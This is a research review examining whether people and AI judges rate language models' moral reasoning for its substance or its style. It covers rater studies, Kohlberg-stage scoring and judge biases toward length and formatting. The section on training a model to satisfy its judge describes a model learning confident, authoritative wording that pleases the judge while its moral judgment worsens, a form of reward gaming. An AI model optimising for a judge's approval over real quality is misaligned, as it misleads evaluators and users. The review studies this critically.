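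The answers dealt with ten scenarios. Five involved moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five involved breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best student answer for each scenario from those that were at least 150 characters long and gave at least one moral reason. The raters also considered each answer's general quality and how far they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same question, and the researchers used its first answer each time, so the selection favoured the students.

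The final sample was 286 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. (The abstract gives 299, which includes 13 people the researchers excluded for failing attention or comprehension checks.) Participants saw the two answers to each scenario side by side and chose one answer or "no preference" for each of ten qualities. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a participant chose its answer minus the number in which they chose the student's. For bias and emotion, a positive lead means that GPT-4's answers seemed less biased or less emotional.

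| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Rater agrees more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| Less emotional | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Less biased | 0.21 (not significant) |
| More compassionate | −0.01 (not significant) |

If raters had expressed a preference in every pair, a lead of 2.96 would mean that they considered GPT-4 more intelligent in about 6.5 of the ten pairs and the student more intelligent in 3.5. For virtue, the split would be about 5.6 to 4.4. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for the ten qualities combined (*r* = .64), but this figure reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4. The typical lead was small, with a median of 1.4 pairs out of ten.

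The reliability coefficient of .82 implies that GPT-4's leads on pairs of the ten qualities correlated at about .32 on average, so people impressed by its intelligence were somewhat more likely to consider it virtuous too. Some of its lead on virtue may therefore be a halo effect, in which people rated GPT-4 as more virtuous because they found it more intelligent.

The statistical tests treat the 286 raters as the sample, which is appropriate for conclusions about raters. For comparing students with GPT-4, however, the sample is ten selected student answers and ten GPT-4 answers. Other scenarios, or a second set of answers from GPT-4, might have produced a larger or smaller lead, and the tests don't account for this uncertainty.

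### Recognising the computer

Before mentioning computers, the researchers asked participants to guess who had written the answers. Only seven suspected a machine, and 153 said undergraduates. Favourable or hostile beliefs about AI therefore can't explain GPT-4's lead. This is the experiment's main strength, especially as the same participants later said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice (an average of 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale).

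The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median score was seven out of ten, and 80 per cent of participants were right about more than half of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for a scenario about setting a fire to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's perceived superiority may have given it away, but participants must have relied at least partly on something else. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, so it should have been easier to recognise in the moral scenarios. Participants identified it slightly less often there, about 70 per cent of the time against 73 per cent for breaches of convention (*p* = .02). When asked what differed between the answers, 70 per cent of participants mentioned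 word choice and the same share mentioned length. The answers did differ in these ways, but participants gave these explanations after the researchers had revealed the computer's involvement, so they may have made them up in hindsight.

### Longer and more formal answers

GPT-4's first answers were much longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues told it to use no more than 600 characters. Its final answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. They chose not to match the lengths more closely because they wanted the answers to stay typical of the model. They varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible, corrected grammatical slips in both sets, and removed phrases like "in my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to begin almost every answer.

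These steps left the word choice mostly unchanged. In the robbery scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student calls this wrong because the man "hurt an innocent man" and robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4's answer describes it as "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. The student's answer has 46 words and GPT-4's has 58.

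GPT-4 and the student both condemn the robbery, objecting to its effect on the victim and to the motive behind it. GPT-4's wording closely resembles that of a postconventional DIT item, while the student talks about the people in the story. The answers also differ in substance. GPT-4 names a right that the robber violated, while the student assumes that the victim was hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention. A careful reader might prefer GPT-4's answer because it is more accurate, and a careless reader because it sounds like a textbook, but both would give the same rating.

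In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues published a critique, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, in the journal that had published the original experiment. Its title attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite the critique as evidence that specialised vocabulary and sophisticated language can predispose people to consider a machine morally superior.

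The word "drives" in the title makes a causal claim that the abstract doesn't support. The abstract summarises the original experiment without describing any change to the wording or giving an effect size. An analysis of the ten original pairs couldn't establish causation either. With so few pairs, a correlation between some feature of the language and GPT-4's lead would have to reach about .63 to be statistically significant, and a researcher who tried twenty features could expect one to pass that test by chance. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the reasoning, because a writer who thinks of a victim's rights will also tend to use the word "right".

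Aharoni and Nahmias published a reply alongside the critique. Liew and colleagues cite both sides for the view that linguistic cues influence how people perceive a model, so the two sides may disagree more about how much style matters than about whether it does. The original article had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use an author's choice of words to work out what the author means. It suggested matching the length of the answers more closely, or even replacing them with illustrations.

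The original results contain some indirect evidence both for and against the idea that formal prose explains GPT-4's higher ratings. GPT-4 had its largest leads on intelligence and rationality and none on compassion, as we would expect if formal prose had made the difference. But careful reasoning that showed little warmth could have produced the same pattern. GPT-4's median lead was 0.9 out of five for the moral wrongs and only 0.4 for the breaches of convention. If GPT-4 wrote in much the same style throughout, style alone should have given it similar leads on both. However, the same style could have been more effective for the moral wrongs, because the language of rights and autonomy suits a discussion of armed robbery but may sound pompous in one about table manners.

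Style was therefore associated with higher ratings in this experiment, but the experiment cannot establish whether style caused them. Testing that would require people to rate different wordings of the same argument.

### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Undergraduates in an introductory course are a fairly weak comparison group. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" in the *New York Times*. Liew and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that people find models' moral guidance more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than guidance from human commentators, including professional ethicists.

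Comparing the model with an expert answers the objection that it merely outperformed beginners, but does less to answer the objection about style. A columnist writes for readers who want to enjoy the column, so he may tell an anecdote or dwell on his doubts, while a model can go straight to the advice and sympathise with the person asking. Liew and colleagues suggest that people may trust such answers because the answers are polished and rich in moral language and empathy. Dillion and colleagues were therefore right to use the word "perceived" in their title. Readers without an ethicist's training may recognise helpful advice, but they are not well placed to notice that one author has overlooked a serious objection.

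In the autumn 2023 pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people with experience of ethical decision-making compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on twenty dilemmas from his column and judged which was more useful. The researchers had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to try to keep differences in style from determining the ratings.

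Giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate allows a better comparison than having it write in its usual manner. But a single example may not be enough to make GPT-4 write like Appiah, and the researchers could confirm that it did only by measuring the style of both sets of answers. Imitation can also affect content. If Appiah's reply weighs the interests of everyone involved before reaching a conclusion, GPT-4 may do the same, and its advice may improve as a result. To learn how much style contributes to the ratings, the researchers would also need ratings of advice that GPT-4 wrote without the example.

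### Agreement with the author's verdict

A rater can also prefer an argument because she agrees with its conclusion, which was a problem in the human tests that Lind designed his questionnaire to improve on. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, one of the ten questions measured agreement, and GPT-4 had a clear lead on it. The selection rules they describe didn't require both answers in a pair to reach the same verdict, so some of GPT-4's lead on virtue or trustworthiness could have come from raters agreeing with its verdicts.

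The problem is more serious when the dilemmas are controversial. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used 60 scenarios from earlier research on moral judgment. Some had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Thirty people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered yes or no to each scenario and wrote a justification.

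A further 153 people evaluated these answers. About half compared human answers with those of davinci-002, and the rest compared human answers with those of davinci-003. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, earning a small payment for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Garcia and colleagues averaged the two agreement responses into one score. The table shows which answers got more agreement and the difference in standard deviations.

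| Scenarios | By actual author | By believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Human (0.58) | Human (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemmas | No significant difference (0.19) | Human (0.31) |
| Personal dilemmas | AI (0.49) | Human (0.50) |

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred the AI's answers to personal dilemmas because they seemed better reasoned, but the verdicts could explain this preference instead. Davinci-003 was less likely than the human authors to approve of the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, and its verdicts depended almost entirely on the type of dilemma. Suppose that raters oppose the sacrifice 75 per cent of the time, human authors oppose it 60 per cent of the time, and the model always opposes it. Raters will agree with the model's verdict in 75 per cent of cases and with a human author's in 55 per cent (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25). The model would then have a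 20-point advantage in agreement even if its justifications were no better than the human authors'.

Raters probably also accepted a justification more easily when they agreed with its conclusion. Their preference for AI answers to personal dilemmas was statistically significant only for davinci-003, the model with the more uniform verdicts.

Garcia and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the words in an answer whether a rater would agree with it, and estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. These words are good clues to the author's verdict, because somebody who writes about the lives an act would save is often defending the sacrifice, whereas somebody who calls it murder is not. The analysis therefore suggests that raters responded to content, but it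 doesn't show that they responded to the quality of the reasoning.

### Believed source and actual source

Raters agreed more with the AI's answers to personal dilemmas than with those written by people, but they also agreed more with answers they believed people had written. These results can both be true because raters often guessed the author wrong. They identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with davinci-002 and 71 per cent with davinci-003.

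| Actual author | Agreement when raters guess "human" | Agreement when raters guess "AI" | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% (70 answers) | 50% (30 answers) | 64% |
| Model | 85% (30 answers) | 65% (70 answers) | 71% |
| Both together | 74.5% | 60.5% | |

The model's answers get seven points more agreement than the human ones, but answers that raters think a human wrote get 14 points more than those they attribute to AI.

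Garcia and colleagues propose that people value the AI's moral arguments but deny it authorship, partly because people favour their own group over outsiders. In the personal dilemmas, however, both effects appear clearly only when the two groups of raters are pooled. Raters who read davinci-003's answers preferred them to human answers, but their agreement hardly depended on who they thought the author was (0.11). Among raters who read davinci-002's answers, belief about authorship made a large difference (0.84), but the preference for the AI's answers was not significant (0.31).

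Raters' disagreement with a justification may also cause their belief that an AI wrote it, rather than the reverse. These beliefs were the raters' own guesses, not assigned by the researchers. A rater who finds a justification cold or mistaken may conclude that a machine wrote it. Paying for correct guesses discourages her from denying the AI credit out of spite, but it doesn't stop her from honestly treating a bad argument as evidence of AI authorship.

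The wording of an answer could affect both a rater's guess about who wrote it and her agreement with it. Suppose a rater expects machines to count lives and also opposes pushing the man off the footbridge. When she reads that the push would save five people, she will tend to guess "AI" and to disagree, although neither response caused the other. To find out whether beliefs about the source change agreement, researchers would have to randomly label the same answers "human" or "AI".

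Liew and colleagues studied people's general beliefs about AI by asking 758 people, nearly all of them university students, to imagine consulting a chatbot about personal moral dilemmas and then rate chatbots on several qualities. Those who found chatbots more likeable and more intelligent also considered them more moral. With the other measured qualities held constant, rating chatbots one standard deviation higher in likeability went with rating them 0.21 higher in morality, compared with 0.20 for intelligence.

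The participants did not rate any moral advice, so the survey provides no evidence about how length or wording affects ratings. Its measure of how human chatbots seem originally included a question about whether they "communicate smoothly and elegantly", but Liew and colleagues dropped that question because it fitted poorly with the others. The results still suggest that people may bring a favourable opinion of chatbots to an argument they know an AI wrote. Blind ratings like those in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem.

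### An attempt to change the prose

Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to resemble human ones by shortening them and adding typing errors. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from the human answers in length or number of errors. Another 77 people evaluated them alongside the human answers.

The rewriting made the AI harder to recognise, and correct guesses fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance. In the personal dilemmas, the new raters agreed about equally with human and AI answers. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the linguistic quality of a moral judgment probably affects how acceptable people find it.

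Their results don't establish this. In personal dilemmas, davinci-002's original answers did not have a significant lead either, so there may have been no advantage for the rewriting to remove. A test across all three sets of answers did find a significant difference (*p* < .001), but one set came from davinci-003, which had a clear lead, so the difference may reflect the change of model rather than style. Shortening a justification can also remove one of its reasons, which changes the content as well as the prose.

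By contrast, another part of the study found that longer answers and answers without typing errors made raters more likely to guess "AI", but neither feature predicted whether they agreed. Writing in the first person predicted agreement only in the rewritten set. Raters thus used these differences to identify the author, but apparently not to judge whether the author was right.

That is some evidence against a crude version of the stylistic explanation, in which people agree with answers because they are longer and cleaner, but it doesn't refute Warren and colleagues' claim about GPT-4. A person can agree with a clumsy argument and still consider its author less intelligent than someone who makes the same point elegantly. Garcia and colleagues asked only about agreement, whereas GPT-4's largest leads in the earlier experiment were on intelligence and rationality. Vocabulary may also matter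 more than length or typing errors, and Garcia and colleagues didn't match it between the human and AI answers.

### How much room the dilemmas leave for reasoning

None of these studies isolates the soundness of the reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues ruled out the influence of beliefs about AI, but the arguments they compared still differed in prose and possibly in verdict. Garcia and colleagues measured those beliefs and changed some of the prose, but combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification in one score. No study ruled out all the other explanations at once, so we can't infer by elimination that a model reasoned better.

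The choice of scenarios makes it harder to separate reasoning from expression. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to rob a stranger at gunpoint, and the explanation takes one sentence. Two writers who understand this will differ mainly in how they word it. GPT-4's lead on the moral scenarios may therefore owe a lot to expression, even if its reasoning would also have been better on a difficult question. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too simple, and suggest using more complex topics and answers from people trained in ethics. They also point out that GPT-4's ability to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention is weak evidence of moral intelligence, since criminal psychopaths can do the same.

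Harder dilemmas give a good reasoner more opportunity to do well, but people also disagree more about the right answer, so the ratings are more likely to reflect which side the author took. A model can get a low score for an excellent argument if its raters reject the conclusion. On easier questions, the ratings are more likely to reflect how well the author writes.

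## Language models as judges of moral reasoning

A model judge is a language model that scores or classifies text written by people or by other models. To assess moral reasoning, a researcher gives the judge a free-text answer to a dilemma and a scoring scheme, and the judge returns a stage or a quality score. Respondents still produce their own reasons, as in Kohlberg's interview, but researchers don't have to train human scorers. The scores are useful only if the judge can distinguish good moral reasoning from text that merely sounds like it.

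### Thirteen models at the top of Kohlberg's scale

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used model judges to assign Kohlberg stages to the answers of 13 language models, from the small Ministral 8B to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The six dilemmas were the Heinz story, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor's duty to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered every dilemma three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. For each of the more than 600 answers, the judge gave a stage, a confidence score and an explanation.

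| Stage | Models' answers | "Typical human" share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The judges placed 86 per cent of the models' answers at Stages 5 and 6, compared with 20 per cent for humans. Larger models scored higher, but size explained only 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

The prompts made no statistically significant difference (*p* = .15), and Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in". That conclusion is too strong, because a test on 13 models could easily miss a real effect. The average stage rose from 5.20 with the plain question to 5.61 with the moral philosopher prompt. If every answer were at Stage 5 or 6, the share at Stage 6 would have tripled, from 20 to 61 per cent.

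Some models also gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling", and it was largest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout.

Kasat and colleagues explain these results with a hypothesis they call "moral ventriloquism". Answers about rights, dignity and universal principles tend to win approval during training, so a model could learn the language of mature moral reasoning without learning the reasoning itself. They acknowledge that this is "a correlational inference, not a proven causal claim", and that the argument may be circular because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward.

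The paper's partial control is Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably received less moral training. The paper reports that this model used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower than comparable general models. But its average of 5.33 was higher than those of six other models, including the similarly sized general model Qwen3-32B (5.00). A better control would compare the same model before and after it was trained to give approved answers.

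### Where the human norms came from

No people answered the six dilemmas, so the comparison with people depends entirely on the six round percentages in the human column. Kasat and colleagues attribute these percentages to the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, and to the wider literature on moral development. Participants in the Moral Machine chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, whereas Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice. The 5 per cent share at Stage 6 is also puzzling, because Kohlberg eventually stopped scoring anyone at that stage.

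The models wrote single answers, with no interviewer to ask what they meant by a phrase like "right to life", so even accurate interview norms would not make their scores comparable to people's. We can't tell how much of the difference between models and people comes from the scoring until the same judges have scored both.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), raters compared moral analyses by people and models on the same cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were significantly worse than people at weighing the importance of moral considerations. No system differed significantly from people in drawing clear moral conclusions.

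*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) is the closest parallel to stage scoring. It uses Robert Kegan's theory of adult development, which describes five stages in how people make sense of experience. Eighty-three people completed 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", and three human raters with basic training in the theory assigned each person a stage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned stages based on the same answers.

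The models and the human raters agreed exactly in 46 per cent of cases and to within half a stage in 83 per cent. The models rated slightly lower on average, at stage 3.44 against the human raters' 3.62, which is evidence that model judges do not always inflate stages. However, when participants' chat histories replaced the sentence completions, the models' ratings were much higher and hardly agreed with the human ratings, so inflation may depend on the kind of text.

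Xiao and colleagues also had 29 language models complete the same sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the large models' answers at an average stage of 3.97, about half a stage above the people's 3.44. In Kasat and colleagues' table, the models average 5.12, almost 1.4 stages above the human norms' 3.75. The comparison is limited because the first study used Kegan's stages and the second used Kohlberg's, and the first study's 83 people came largely from professional and academic networks. Still, the gap was much smaller in Xiao and colleagues' study, where models judged both sets of answers.

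### Agreement among judges

Kasat and colleagues tested their scoring with three judges, which assigned average stages of 5.42 (GPT-4), 5.47 (Claude Sonnet) and 5.35 (Llama-3). They interpret these similar averages as high agreement, but judges can have similar averages and still disagree on many answers. For example, two judges that each put a random 40 per cent of answers at Stage 6 and the rest at Stage 5 would both average 5.4 but agree on only about 52 per cent of answers.

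The reported standard deviations, from 0.28 to 0.34, can't describe individual answers either, because whole-number scores with an average of 5.42 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The reported figures presumably describe averages over groups of answers, which can hide much disagreement. When Contreras compared model judges with human raters on 300 individual samples of text, the correlations ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. They improved substantially when he averaged the ratings for each model.

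Even perfect agreement among judges could come from a shared bias. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to a Thai law exam. Where the grading rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split between two defensible readings, while nearly all the models adopted the reading that most examiners favoured. A researcher who saw only the models' grades would not have known the other reading existed.

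Models may share a stereotype of how people at each Kegan stage sound. Before studying real people, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write answers for imaginary people at given stages. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini identified the intended stage in all 138 cases. Human raters identified it in 65 per cent of the 46 cases they saw, although they were never wrong by more than half a stage.

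Shared errors also limit the benefit of using a panel of judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy because the judges' votes were not independent. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. This falls to 71 per cent under the paper's statistical model if their votes correlate at .5.

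Six of the 13 models that Kasat and colleagues tested come from the same families as the judges. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges still favoured models from their own families after controls for length. This bias could affect the comparison between models, but it can't explain the high stages assigned to the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

Comparing model judges with people is a better test. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators classifying moral verdicts agreed with each other at a kappa of .59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was .41. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a correlation of .58 between models' and people's ratings of utilitarian reasoning. Model judges therefore partly agree with people about moral text, but they are far from interchangeable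 with human scorers.

### Consistent answers and mismatched choices

The models reached similar stages on every dilemma, with averages ranging only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues consider this a sign of rigidity, and argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

But only the stage labels were similar across dilemmas. The models' choices varied greatly: they nearly always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise stories, and nearly always chose to follow it in the doctor story. The labels had little room to vary, because the scale ends at 6 and most answers scored 5 or 6. Similar labels therefore don't show that the models gave similar answers to different dilemmas.

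Judge inflation could produce this ceiling. Kasat and colleagues say that uniform inflation can't explain the consistency across dilemmas, but a judge that pushes most scores towards the top of the scale will also remove most of the differences between them.

Inflation could also create the apparent mismatch between reasons and choices, if it raises the stage of the reasons but leaves the classification of the choices unchanged. That classification is doubtful anyway, because the study's figures label rule-breaking as the "principled" action, while people can defend either choice at almost any stage. For example, a model that says the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own lives follows a rule for a postconventional reason, and it would be a mistake to count this as decoupling.

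### Conflicting figures

To compare the models with the human norms, Kasat and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far two distributions are from their average, and in bits it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

*JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2.*

*p* is the models' share at a stage and *q* is the human share. For the pooled table, the two sums are 0.37 and 0.34, so the divergence is about 0.36 bits. Some researchers use the square root, which they call a distance and which would be 0.60 here. Kasat and colleagues report a mean of 0.71 without a unit.

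The higher figure may be correct, because the paper averages the divergences of separate models. For example, it reports that one model gave only Stage 5 answers and another only Stage 6 answers. These two models diverge from the norms by 0.68 and 0.86 bits, but their combined answers diverge by only 0.63 bits. Other figures in the paper are harder to reconcile.

| Result | Reported in one place | Reported in another |
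|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human norms | 0.20 to 0.76, depending on the model | Above 0.60 for every model |
| Answers at Stage 4 | 10% of all answers | About 11% for two models, none for the others |
| Consistency across dilemmas | Above .90 for every model | "Notably low" for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Relation between complex syntax and stage | Correlation of .55 (*p* < .01) | No significant correlation |

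Stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models would make up less than 2 per cent of the total. The averages don't match either, since the pooled table implies an average stage of 5.12, while the 13 models' reported averages have a mean of 5.38. Some results may count every answer, while others count one combined score for each set of three.

Despite all these conflicts, the general finding holds that model judges place most of these answers at the top two stages. The size of the difference from people is not established, because both the divergence and the norms behind it are uncertain.

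The conflict over syntax matters more for validity. In one analysis, complex syntax and semantic density were the strongest predictors of a postconventional classification. Kasat and colleagues take this to mean that larger models mostly add rhetorical richness, but the judges may have assigned higher stages to denser prose. Almost every answer classified as Stage 6 also contained keywords typical of that stage, the kind of verbal labels Kohlberg told his scorers not to trust.

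### Length, confidence and formatting

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured judge bias in Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. The model wrote eight arguments about each of a series of moral dilemmas from classic novels, then compared the arguments in pairs and judged which was better. An argument one standard deviation longer than the others in its group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher.

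The judge also favoured confident language. After the researchers added a penalty for length, words of necessity such as "must" and "should" had the strongest positive association with reward of all the style features they report. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of these words was associated with a reward 0.12 standard deviations higher. These results are correlational, and arguments that use "must" may in fact reach clearer conclusions.

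Experiments on general text can separate style from content more cleanly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with equivalent content, but one answer was longer or used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair judge should have called every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

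| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it in 73 to 97 per cent of the same pairs.

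Bias towards length varies more. It depends on the judge, the language and the kind of text:

- In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators called two answers a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent in Yoruba and 79 per cent in Spanish.
- In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, model judges had a length bias of 17.3 per cent and human judges one of 12.9 per cent.
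- In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, researchers padded answers with filler. The resulting bias fell from 0.55 for a very small judge to about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

Human judges in *MTalk-Bench* also preferred longer answers, so a model judge can agree well with people partly because it shares their bias. In most of these experiments, judges chose between two answers, whereas Kasat and colleagues' judges classified one answer at a time. The biases may therefore be weaker or stronger in stage scoring, and these figures are not enough to calculate how many Stage 5 classifications were due to style.

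### Training a model to satisfy its judge

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also provide better evidence than Kasat and colleagues that a model can learn to sound more authoritative without judging better. They trained the model on 156 dilemmas, using the judge's preferences as the reward and keeping the length penalty in place. Because this was an experiment, they could compare the model before and after training.

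The judge had seemed sound beforehand. On pairs of ordinary arguments that people had rated, it picked the human favourite in 78.5 per cent of the pairs for which it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. It agreed with people 55 per cent of the time, which is near chance, when their preference was slight, and 93 per cent of the time when it was strong.

During training, the model's use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and it gave fewer reasons introduced by "because". It also became more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas, changing its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases when the researchers reversed the options, down from 14.3 per cent. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. When people asked for advice about their own conflicts, it accepted their description of the problem slightly more often, in 7.5 per cent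 of cases rather than 5.2 per cent.

This supports one part of the ventriloquism hypothesis, that training can change a model's moral language without improving its moral judgment. It doesn't show that ordinary training did the same to the 13 models. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, which judged its own arguments, and no person rated the arguments it wrote after training.

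### Understanding without human stages

Kasat and colleagues expected a model that could really reason about morality to progress through Kohlberg's stages as it grew larger and end up mostly at Stage 4, like most adults. They were using a theory of how children develop as a test of understanding. Children move through the stages as they gain experience of other people and society. Language models learn from text written mostly by adults, including moral philosophy, so they might learn the concepts in a different order or all at once.

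A model that has skipped Stage 4 may understand Stage 5 arguments or may only imitate them, and its stage scores are compatible with both. The order in which it learned the stages doesn't settle the question. An adult who studies English to practise law may learn the word "liability" before "ladybird", and her teacher would find out whether she understood "liability" by asking her to apply it to a case. The smallest model in the study was already at Stage 5, so any earlier progress would have occurred in models that the researchers didn't test.

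Judges can also give models too little credit. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a test in which a judge checks models' moral analyses against criteria written by philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6 had met 71 per cent of the weighted criteria on a sample of 100 cases. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write its own criteria, these covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. The model could evidently identify some considerations that it had left out of its answers.

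GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44 per cent of criteria that it had classified as too specific. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed. A low score from a model judge may therefore reflect the wording of the criteria.

The higher scores are not strong evidence of understanding either. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no people completed the same analysis task, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Rewriting may also have made the criteria too easy. Gemma 3 4B met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956.

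## Study designs that separate understanding from style

To separate the effects of reasoning and wording on ratings, researchers can try to subtract the effect of wording afterwards, or write their materials so that reasoning and wording vary independently. They can also set tasks in which impressive wording doesn't help.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Statistical correction needs a large set of choices between pairs of answers. The usual model describes each choice by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of preferring answer A divided by the probability of preferring B. Log-odds of 0 mean that each answer is equally likely to win. The correction adds terms for style:

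*log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A − quality of B) + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting.*

A computer finds the qualities and weights that together best fit all the choices. It can estimate *w₁* because the same author's answers vary in length, so it can compare how often her longer and shorter answers win. Setting both style differences to zero then gives the preference we would expect if the answers had matched on both.

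Suppose raters prefer A's moral arguments to B's 65 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.62. A's answers are typically one unit longer and half a unit more heavily formatted than B's, and the estimated weights are 0.4 per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of formatting. Length then contributes 0.40 to the log-odds and formatting contributes 0.10. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to a preference of 53 per cent, so length and formatting account for most of A's lead.

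*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied an early version of this correction, for length only, to an automatic test. In this test, a GPT-4 judge compares models' answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The researchers told the baseline model to write either very briefly or in great detail, then compared the results with its normal answers.

| Instruction | Win rate before correction | Win rate after correction |
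|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction removed nearly all the advantage of the detailed answers, but the concise ones still lost more often than they won. The correction may have been too weak for short answers, or the concise answers may have left out something useful, and the regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

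Controlling for length can remove credit for better reasoning, especially in moral arguments, where a longer argument may contain another sound reason. Suppose an author sometimes adds a second reason, which takes 40 words and makes her more likely to win. If nothing else makes her answers longer, a statistical model that controls for length will attribute the whole advantage to length and remove it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length may go with real quality and that their correction doesn't account for this.

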